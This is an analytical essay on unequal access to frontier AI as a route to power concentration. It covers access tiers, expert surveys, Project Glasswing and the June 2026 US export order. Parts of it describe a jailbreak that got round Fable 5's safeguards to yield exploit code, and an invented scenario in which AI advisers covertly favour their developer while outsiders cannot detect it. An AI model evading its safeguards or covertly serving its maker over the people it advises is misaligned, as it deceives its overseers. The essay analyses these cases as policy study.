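# Unequal access to advanced AI as a catastrophic risk

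## Levels of access to advanced AI, and how a gap could become a catastrophe

A handful of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, build frontier AI models, which are those at or near the highest capability at a given time. Few people can use the best of them. Developers usually give their own staff a new model before any customer, they release some models only to chosen organisations, and much of the public uses only what apps offer for free.

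Nearly every new technology has been available to only a few people at first. Some researchers worry that a company, a government or a small group inside either could have a much stronger AI than everyone else and use it to take power permanently. This could happen even if the AI did exactly what its holders wanted. Other researchers expect AI to become so cheap and common that no such lead will last. Still others are more worried about wide access, because it would give criminals and terrorists access too.

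### Who can use what

Access comes in steps, roughly in this order from most to least:

1. Internal models. A developer can run its newest model on its own work for months before release, or never release it at all. Its staff can use the model without the filters that customers meet, and on as many chips as the company will spare.
2. Vetted access. The developer or a government picks the users, usually because the model could do serious damage in the wrong hands.
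3. Paid access. Anyone with the money can subscribe, or pay by the amount of text the model processes. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse requests or close the account.
4. Free tiers. The same companies give away a weaker model, or a small daily ration of a good one.
5. Open weights. The developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone may download and run them.
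6. None. Some people have no connection or no device, and some live where their own government or the provider blocks the service.

Open-weight models do not fit neatly into this order of access levels. The best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by some months, but nobody can switch off a downloaded copy or change its terms, as a provider can for a paying customer. It may also be more capable than what a free tier offers. The access gap between two parties is the difference in capability between the best AI each can use, and it does not measure how much control each has over that AI.

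The access gap also leaves out compute, the chips and running time needed to train or run AI models. Suppose two firms have the same model, but one can run ten copies around the clock and the other can run ten million. Their access gap is zero, yet the second firm can do more work in an afternoon than the first can in a decade. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, therefore treats unequal access to hardware and unequal access to models as separate routes to power, and points out that three companies control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute.

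They treat unequal advantage as a further category. A developer might sell its models to the whole world and still keep almost all of the profit because of how the market works. This distinction matters when interpreting AI companies' promises. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Our principles* that people should hold power over superintelligence in a decentralised way, and that the company aimed to put general AI in as many hands as possible. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that Altman had left out any mention of competing providers. OpenAI could give everyone access and still remain the central supplier.

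Even people with access to advanced AI may get little from it. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in closing that gap, but the observation is sound, because a subscription does not shift the balance of power if nobody knows how to use it.

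### Why inequality alone is not a catastrophe

The world is already very unequal. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, says that over 800 million people live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. But it also says that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%, so power is still spread out enough for others to push back.

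People can resist the powerful partly because the powerful need soldiers to obey, officials to carry out orders, and workers to earn the wages that governments tax. Ball (2026), in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, treats this dependence as central to the problem. Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team and writes there in a personal capacity, fears that autonomous weapons and revenue from data centres could let a state do without its people's cooperation, even while elections continue as before.

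It is hard to judge a gap in access by its size without also knowing what the side with better access can do with its advantage and whether anyone can undo the result. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population but humanity can eventually recover, and existential if humanity cannot recover. By this definition, a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove counts as existential even if it kills no one.

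Stead and Hobbs have the most useful definition for cases that involve unequal access. Extreme AI-driven power concentration, in their sense, requires three things to happen:

- AI lets a single actor or small group acquire power. One laboratory might automate its own research, for example, and improve its models so quickly that a modest lead becomes an enormous one.
- The actor uses that power to disempower most people. A company whose AI had become indispensable to governments and industries could dictate terms to them and ignore regulation.
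- The new order becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. A ruler with loyal AI systems in those posts would have no such coalition to fear.

A developer with a huge lead that sells its best model to anyone meets the first condition at most. An ordinary dictatorship disempowers its citizens but still has officers who may rebel. Since Stead and Hobbs mean the disempowerment of most people in the world, even a successful AI-assisted coup in one country would not meet the definition unless its leaders could extend their reach. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that no single government makes all the important decisions today, so seizing one might still leave a group far from controlling the future. A weakness of the definition is that it gives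 no measure of how much power people must lose to count as severely disempowered, so two observers could disagree about the same country.

### Lag, speed and the size of the gap

It is easier to say how far behind someone is in months than in capability. The lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability and the moment another party can use a model that matches it. Turning a lag into a gap requires one more quantity:

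access gap ≈ lag × speed of progress

When a follower trails the leader by a fixed time, faster progress widens the gap in ability, because the gap is whatever the leader gained during that time. In a hypothetical case where the best models gain 2 points a month on a test of ability, a rival four months behind is 8 points short. If progress triples to 6 points a month and the rival is still four months behind, the shortfall grows to 24 points, as much as a full year's lag would have meant at the old speed.

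Test scores are a poor measure of how much a gap between two AIs matters. An eight-point difference might mean that one writes slightly better essays than the other, or that only one of them can break into a power grid.

The bigger assumption is that the lag stays the same. If the rival also speeds up threefold, and catching up takes a fixed amount of work, then what used to take four months now takes about six weeks and the gap stays at 8 points. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on why the rival is behind. Better AI tools could help it copy a published method sooner, but they would do less to speed up building a power station. And if the leader's new speed comes from a model it keeps to itself, the rival gets no help from that model and the lag grows.

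### Where the idea came from

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a summary of the relevant chapter for a reading group, defines this as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Whether an AI project gets one depends on how far it is ahead of the next project. In the past, leading projects were ahead by a few months to a few years, which would usually be too little to conquer anything. But Bostrom thought that AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a very short time. A second project could then start the same transition before the first had finished and still be too far behind to compete when the first completed it.

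Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the opposing view in the same post, that new technologies usually spread. A small group with an invention earns most by selling it widely, and the rest of the world is so much larger that it soon overtakes a group that keeps its invention to itself. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. He added in the discussion below the post that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. Grace noted that an AI could also be more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone an advantage, if thousands of different owners each ran their own copies.

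Much of the later argument has been about how quickly AI would advance. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an undated essay, holds that systems built like today's language models would take months or years to become strongly superintelligent, not the hours or weeks that Bostrom's contemporaries had imagined, and that several projects would probably be advancing at once. It also raises practical objections: a new weapon requires experiments and industry as well as intelligence, the victim may still have nuclear missiles, and secrets leak. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already disputed that slower progress removes the danger, using a toy model of how one project might get between 0.3 and 3 years ahead of all others. Such short leads could matter if progress speeds up. At ten times the present pace, a three-year lead would equal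 thirty years of progress at today's rate. Kokotajlo described the case as an argument by historical analogy, at best one among many, which seems fair.

Bostrom had asked whether some project might come to dominate the world. Meanwhile, OpenAI, which hoped to be that project, had addressed the concern in its founding documents. Its mission statement for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) found in the company's filings, included the aim of spreading AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further and promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", though the word "unduly" leaves a good deal of room for interpretation.

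By September 2025, 80,000 Hours had listed extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, but counted only a few dozen people working on it. Its account is broader than Bostrom's and includes three routes to such power. A group could seize a government, which the research group Forethought has examined in a full report. Someone could become so wealthy that they can ignore governments. Or a group could interfere with what people know, so that they fail to notice what is happening or cannot organise against it. 80,000 Hours says the experts it consulted disagree about which route matters most, and it suspects that the danger lies in the combination.

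In an invented scenario in the profile, a company called Apex AI automates its research, wins seats on a secret government council and supplies the council's AI advisers, all without a coup. Insiders use the best systems, while most citizens get limited consumer versions. The advisers quietly favour Apex, and the models available to outsiders are too weak to detect it. The scenario isn't evidence that events would go this way, but it illustrates how a gap in access could leave the people responsible for checking whoever has the better AI unable to do so.

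### How seriously experts take it

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best survey evidence. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then revise their answers. The panel had 272 members in 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Members rated whichever of 24 risks they felt competent to judge. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democratic norms. Members did this once assuming that nobody adds new safeguards, and once assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

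"Power centralization" ranked near the top for average severity, at 3.47 out of 5, against 3.49 for the three risks tied in first place (dangerous AI capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks). The panel estimated an 18.0% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 without new safeguards (confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and 11% with them. All members also picked the three risks that concerned them most, and 23.5% included power centralization, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. One expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often also the best placed to capture its benefits.

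The 18% estimate covers more than extreme power concentration. The description that panel members rated included unfair distribution of benefits and rising inequality, and a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues suspect that authoritarian lock-in is comparable in severity to 100 million deaths, far above the threshold they used. They also warn that people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The panel also disagreed more about power centralization than about risks with a historical record. The survey is still tentative evidence that people who study AI risks rank concentrated power in the same class as weapons and cyberattacks.

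*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) sets a stricter standard of proof. Its failure-mode analysis traces how a harm would have to spread and which safeguards would have to fail along the way. It concludes that concentration of power alone does not establish either catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, which it defines as humanity losing both its influence over the long-term future and any realistic means of regaining it. Anyone who claims that a gap leads to either outcome must also explain how the power holder's influence becomes harmful and why courts, rivals, voters or other means of correction do not stop it. This is close to requiring separate evidence for the second and third parts of Stead and Hobbs's definition.

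Sienicki and Sienicki add that wide diffusion is not automatically safe either. Ball, who works at a company that favours wide diffusion, agrees, and says it would also be a failure to balance power if any malicious individual could easily harm millions.

### Two expectations

People who expect a lasting gap point first to the automation of AI research. Once AI systems can do this research themselves, each generation can help build the next, and 80,000 Hours thinks the first developer to reach this point could extend its lead faster than competitors can catch up. Access might narrow at the same time, because developers have more reason to withhold a model as it becomes more dangerous and less reason to sell it if competition weakens. The leader could then use its advantage to keep others from catching up.

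People who expect broad diffusion think AI will spread like most useful technologies. In their view, automated research may give only a small boost, competitors will catch up, and companies will keep selling better models because that is how they make money. Fortune (2026) quotes Altman as wanting to make AI "too cheap to meter" and to "flood the world with intelligence". In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) compare AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s. They set OpenAI the goal of giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI, an AI able to do most economically valuable work, but they do not expect this future to arrive by itself.

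## Claude Mythos Preview: a model released only to chosen organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could use to break in. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own systems first.

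Developers had held models back before. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried about propaganda. The British defence think tank RUSI cites this precedent in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. But organisations left without Mythos Preview had more to lose than those left without GPT-2, because the same flaws might be in their own systems.

### What the model could do

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day flaws (flaws unknown to the software's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated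 tests had run five million times without detecting it.

Developers had already fixed the flaws that Anthropic described in detail. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. The hash would let it prove later what it had known, without revealing the flaws to attackers in the meantime.

Mythos Preview had real hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests and found that the model could carry out a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish. By June, Anthropic's partners had used it to find more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity. Still, a company gains when people think its model is too powerful to sell, and ORF Middle East, a think tank, calls Glasswing partly a containment strategy and partly a marketing tactic.

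Anthropic withheld the model from the public because its ability to find security flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. A public version would need safeguards that block harmful requests without blocking honest security work, and Anthropic did not yet have them. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first, and said it eventually wanted ordinary users to have models of this class.

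### Who got access

Anthropic named 12 launch partners, including itself. The others were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud division, the chip designers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. All 12 have their headquarters in the United States. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered the whole group up to $100 million in free use.

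ORF Middle East reports that the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to expand access to 120 organisations, citing national security and a shortage of compute. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

On 2 June, Anthropic expanded access to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. The new organisations were in "more than 15 countries" according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), or 15 according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Many worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic chose organisations where losing control of their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

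Anthropic did not name the organisations. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, drawing on TechCrunch, cited a Financial Times report that listed 14 countries friendly to the United States, including Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. The Financial Times also reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

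In the June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. One week later it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with added safeguards, and limited Mythos 5 itself to vetted users. An Anthropic executive told Axios that the safeguards were deliberately cautious and would block some legitimate security work. The public had waited nine weeks for a model of this class. Three days after the release, a US government order led Anthropic to suspend both models.

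### OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI restricted what users could do with its model more than who could use it. It released GPT-5.5 to everyone in late April, with safeguards, and on 7 May offered a variant called GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that verified defenders could also use ordinary GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so that security teams could stage attacks on systems they had permission to test, and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

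Shortly afterwards, OpenAI brought these levels of access into a wider cybersecurity initiative called Daybreak. The trade publication CyberScoop described Daybreak as more open than Anthropic's approach, though still restricted, in *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity*.

Anthropic's lead was short. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, which came out about two weeks after the Glasswing announcement, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws.

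In August OpenAI split Daybreak into two access levels, Blue for most defenders and Red for specialists. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how many of a set of advanced security requests the company's models carried out. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them, or 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, completed 95.0%. The test measures willingness more than skill, and the general model did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on some of OpenAI's other security tests. The gap still matters because a defender whose AI refuses to help is little better off than one who has no AI.

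### Vetted access to the newest models

Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, but only vetted users can use Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the underlying model is the same and that Fable has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Outside those fields, the two perform almost equally. On a test of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and the difference came from tasks where the safeguards intervened. Mythos 5.2 costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview.

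The difference is large in cybersecurity because the public models block most work in that field, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access, and security professionals can apply for one of them. OpenAI has kept its two Daybreak access levels, and its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses fewer requests only for users with Red access.

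| Level | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Mythos 5.2 for investigating attacks, analysing malicious software and checking suspected flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Mythos 5.2 for authorised test attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Mythos 5.2 for authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
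| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on some older models, but standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra |

An independent researcher with a passport and a paid subscription can therefore get Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The same researcher cannot apply for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals. Anthropic reviews every application for the top level of access together with the US government. Most operators of critical infrastructure don't need that level, but a foreign company that wanted it to test its own country's power grid would have to pass that review.

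On 30 November, Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through a government cloud service (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders*, 2026).

### How unequal access becomes unequal defence

Selective release can leave some organisations much more exposed than others, even if nobody with access misuses the model. By the time attackers obtain a similar model, the organisations with access have found and repaired their security flaws, while the others still have theirs.

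In an invented example, an organisation needs nine months from first access to repair its systems, and attackers catch up six months after the first release. An organisation with access from the first day is still exposed for three months. One that gets access four months late finishes in month 13, so it is exposed for seven. In general:

months exposed = delay in getting access + repair time − time until attackers catch up

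If the answer is negative, the organisation finishes in time and is not exposed. Suppose a third organisation is never put on the list and gets a comparable model only in month six, when the attackers do. It is exposed for the full nine months.

Faster repair helps as much as earlier access. If repairs took six months instead of nine, the first organisation would be safe and the second would be exposed for four months. Anthropic said in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to checking, reporting and repairing them. In a joint report covered by CyberScoop, three security organisations said defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. Anthropic later offered $35 million in credits to help open-source maintainers, as described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

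The formula assumes each organisation runs only its own software. But most use the same operating systems and browsers, so a fix by one Glasswing partner can protect millions of outsiders once they install the update. Outsiders get no such help with software that only they use, such as a ministry's own tax system.

Updates also carry a risk, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. In Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on a publicly known Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Once attackers have a model like that, an organisation that takes weeks to install updates could be in more danger after a fix comes out than before.

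It is hard to say when attackers will have models of this class. Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have them within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI had one much sooner, but criminals can't use it freely because OpenAI can refuse their requests. Open-weight models, which have no provider to refuse a request, were about eight months behind the American frontier in April, by a US government estimate. Attackers can also use less capable models. RUSI points to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercial model and its own tools to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in 2025.

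### The case for defenders first

Researchers call this kind of policy differential access. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a range of options for AI with cyber capabilities. Developers would promote access to the less risky capabilities, manage access to more dangerous ones, and deny access by default to the most dangerous. Even under the strictest option, defenders would get priority, so that they can prepare before attackers have the same tools.

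Restricted release is attractive because, in the example above, it leaves no organisation exposed for longer than open release would, and many are exposed for less time. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, without safeguards, attackers would have had it too, and every organisation would have been exposed for nine months. With a restricted release, the early group is exposed for three months, the late group for seven, and those who never get access for nine.

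This conclusion assumes that attackers spread their efforts the same way in both cases. They might instead turn to whoever is still vulnerable. If large American banks have repaired their systems, a criminal group has more reason to attack a bank in a country with no access. The restricted release would then have prevented some of the harm but shifted some of it onto outsiders.

Anthropic's decision in June to release Fable 5 suggests a better comparison between a restricted release and a public one with safeguards. A public release with safeguards lets ordinary developers repair much of their code, but only if attackers cannot get around the safeguards. A nine-week delay to improve the safeguards seems a small drawback, as long as the organisations that most need the model get it in the meantime.

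### Complaints from those left out

On 5 May Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in Singapore, told parliament that the government had no direct access to Mythos and warned against assuming that it would always get frontier models early. ORF Middle East describes similar alarm in Germany, where the central bank called publicly for European access, and in India, where the finance minister held an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments body. None of the three countries could compel a private American company to give them access.

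The June expansion met some of these demands, since the Financial Times list of countries included Germany and India. Singapore was not on it, though the list may have been incomplete.

The complaint from middle powers, countries with significant economic or military power but no frontier AI developer, extends beyond Mythos Preview. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that most governments and central banks could come to depend on American firms for their cybersecurity. People without access also know less about what the models can do, which makes planning harder. A country could align itself with the United States or China for protection, but this would not guarantee it the best model in a crisis. Chatham House would prefer middle powers to share information about threats and bargain with the companies as a bloc.

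RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give users different levels of access, but objects that companies have been making up the rules as they go. It asks who sets the levels, by what published criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. It also expects exclusion to push countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese.

Not every regulator outside the United States wanted wider access. Switzerland's financial regulator warned that making models like Mythos available without controls would itself be a "systemic risk". Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run this kind of work.

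Since then, the companies have answered some of RUSI's questions. Anthropic now lists the evidence that each kind of applicant needs, which is a clear improvement on an unpublished list of partners. Excluded organisations still have few options. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but it decides each time, and it alone judges whether a user has broken its policies and should lose access. This is a weak arrangement for a tool that a country's banks and hospitals need for their defence, though it may be normal for a software company.

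### Does selective release make a seizure of power more likely?

A group with sole access to a model like Mythos Preview could in principle break into ministries, banks and communications networks, while its targets would have no comparable way to find their own weaknesses. This would give the group a serious advantage in a coup.

Project Glasswing was far from this. A rival had nearly matched the model within weeks, around 200 organisations had access by June, and their work with it removed flaws that a plotter would have needed. Under Stead and Hobbs's definition of extreme power concentration, the episode at most gave a few actors a way to gain power. They did not use it to disempower anyone, and with such a short lead they had little chance of making any advantage permanent.

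The weeks before the announcement are more worrying, because Anthropic knew of unrepaired flaws in every major operating system and had not yet announced its findings. Anthropic reported flaws to the people who could fix them, but another developer or an intelligence agency could have kept them secret and stockpiled them to break into its opponents' systems.

Control over which organisations get access is a second source of power. The White House had already blocked one expansion of the list before 2 June, when President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government test certain models before release. Compliance is voluntary, but RUSI notes that a classified threshold determines which models are covered, and warns that companies negotiating alone with Washington have little leverage to refuse. A government that wanted to stay in power illegally could use such influence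 to deny opposition parties, newspapers or courts the best defences, and then hack those organisations.

There is no evidence that anyone used Glasswing in this way, and doing so would be harder now that individuals and non-profits can apply for Mythos themselves. The episode probably made a seizure of power only slightly more likely, mainly by getting companies and officials used to deciding together who may defend themselves. How much that matters depends on whether outsiders can check the decisions. Nobody outside the US government can check whether it is keeping to a classified threshold. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but its powers are set out in published law, so a company or a court can tell when it has exceeded them.

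## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview, but two months later the US government decided who could use the models that followed. On 12 June 2026, the government issued an order barring all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer worldwide. The government withdrew the order after 18 days.

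### From release to reversal

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, the public counterpart of the restricted Mythos 5. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that the researchers used this jailbreak to get the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on a Friday. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", in any country. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

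After two weeks of talks, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). A source told Reuters that these partners were more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). All were American, though their foreign employees could also use the model. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

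On the same day, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20, all approved by the government. OpenAI was not ordered to do this, as President Trump's executive order of 2 June had only invited developers to show the government certain models up to 30 days before trusted partners received them. But OpenAI's main rival had just lost its two best models overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

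Lutnick lifted all the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak and admitted that it would frustrate users by blocking some harmless requests. It had also promised to work with the government on security rules for future models, report malicious activity, and give chosen government partners more early access. The foreign organisations in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5, while Anthropic discussed their access with the government. The government also dropped its limits on GPT-5.6.

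### The arguments over the order

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. It did cite laws against exporting civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking ability of Mythos through Fable, and that Anthropic had dismissed the government's concerns. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

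Anthropic objected to the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the demonstration it had seen involved a few minor flaws that were already public, and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and said that recalling models over them would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

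The government has not published the evidence needed to judge how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic's first account was somewhat too reassuring because it left out the working exploit code that the company later acknowledged. But even if the jailbreak was serious, the order was poorly suited to the stated fear. Barring a Canadian law firm or a British engineer at Anthropic does little to stop Chinese military intelligence, which could also try to get access through an American front company.

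The legal basis was weak too. The Commerce Department had said in three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sees a model's answers but not its code or parameters. The same export rules do not treat showing a foreigner compiled software as an export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. That would weaken a government argument that access is an export because a rival could copy a model by training on its answers.

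The choice of who got access back drew separate criticism. The administration did not say how it had vetted the 100 or so organisations, and OpenAI did not name its 20. Altman did not object to thorough safety testing, but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked for the criteria in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities.

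Anthropic had not published its full list of Glasswing partners either, but a company that Anthropic turns down can still try OpenAI. If the government controls both developers' lists, a company or newspaper that has angered the president may have no other developer to try.

### How control of access becomes leverage

A government that can switch off another country's AI can threaten to do so. The threat grows as companies, hospitals and ministries reorganise their work around a foreign model and lose the staff or systems they would need without it. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, suggests in the June 2026 interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that the dominant country might then demand land, a military base or a natural resource. It might not need to threaten anyone openly if other governments already know it could cut off their access.

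A cut-off causes disruption while everyone switches to something else, then continuing harm from using a worse substitute. The amount of disruption depends on how heavily a country relies on the model. The June order caused little harm of either kind, since the public had used Fable 5 for only three days and still had Anthropic's older models and GPT-5.5. It is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a longer, wider cut-off would do to an economy that depends on AI.

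Such leverage matters for extreme power concentration because, under Stead and Hobbs's definition, a group that seized one government would still have to disempower most people elsewhere. If other countries depended on that government's AI, the group could demand concessions from them without invading. But a country with its own food, energy and army can refuse and accept being poorer, so dependence does not by itself amount to disempowerment.

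The United States had already tried to ration access to AI hardware. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of advanced chips country by country and placed controls on model weights, the trained parameters. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Limits on chips work slowly because chips that a country has already bought keep running. On the day it arrived, the June order stopped a service that people were using. Foreign governments could also read the chip rule in advance, whereas Anthropic learned of the new policy from a private letter.

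### What the quick reversal shows

Cutting off access took only one letter to one company, with no vote in Congress and no approval from a judge. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same day. In July, a senior Commerce official told a congressional committee that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

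Keeping access closed was harder than cutting it off. Anthropic, last valued at more than $900 billion, had filed to sell shares to the public, and it described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Members of Congress wanted answers by 26 June, the day the government began to relent. The administration was also trying to promote American AI abroad, and foreign buyers had just learned that their access could be cut off on a Friday evening.

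The reversal is still weak evidence that pressure would end a future cut-off. Anthropic fixed the jailbreak and made promises, so the government could say it had what it wanted. The public evidence of commercial pressure is also much clearer than that of diplomatic pressure. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, which does not suggest allied governments had much influence.

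Anthropic's inability to check nationality may have helped foreign users, because Americans lost access too and had their own reasons to complain. If developers learn to identify foreign users instantly, a future government could cut off only those users, and much of the domestic pressure would disappear. In his letter, which the law firm Spencer Fane analysed in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

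### Leicht's three constraints

A month before the order, Leicht predicted in *Cut Off* that access to the best AI would soon become scarce and selective. He gave three reasons.

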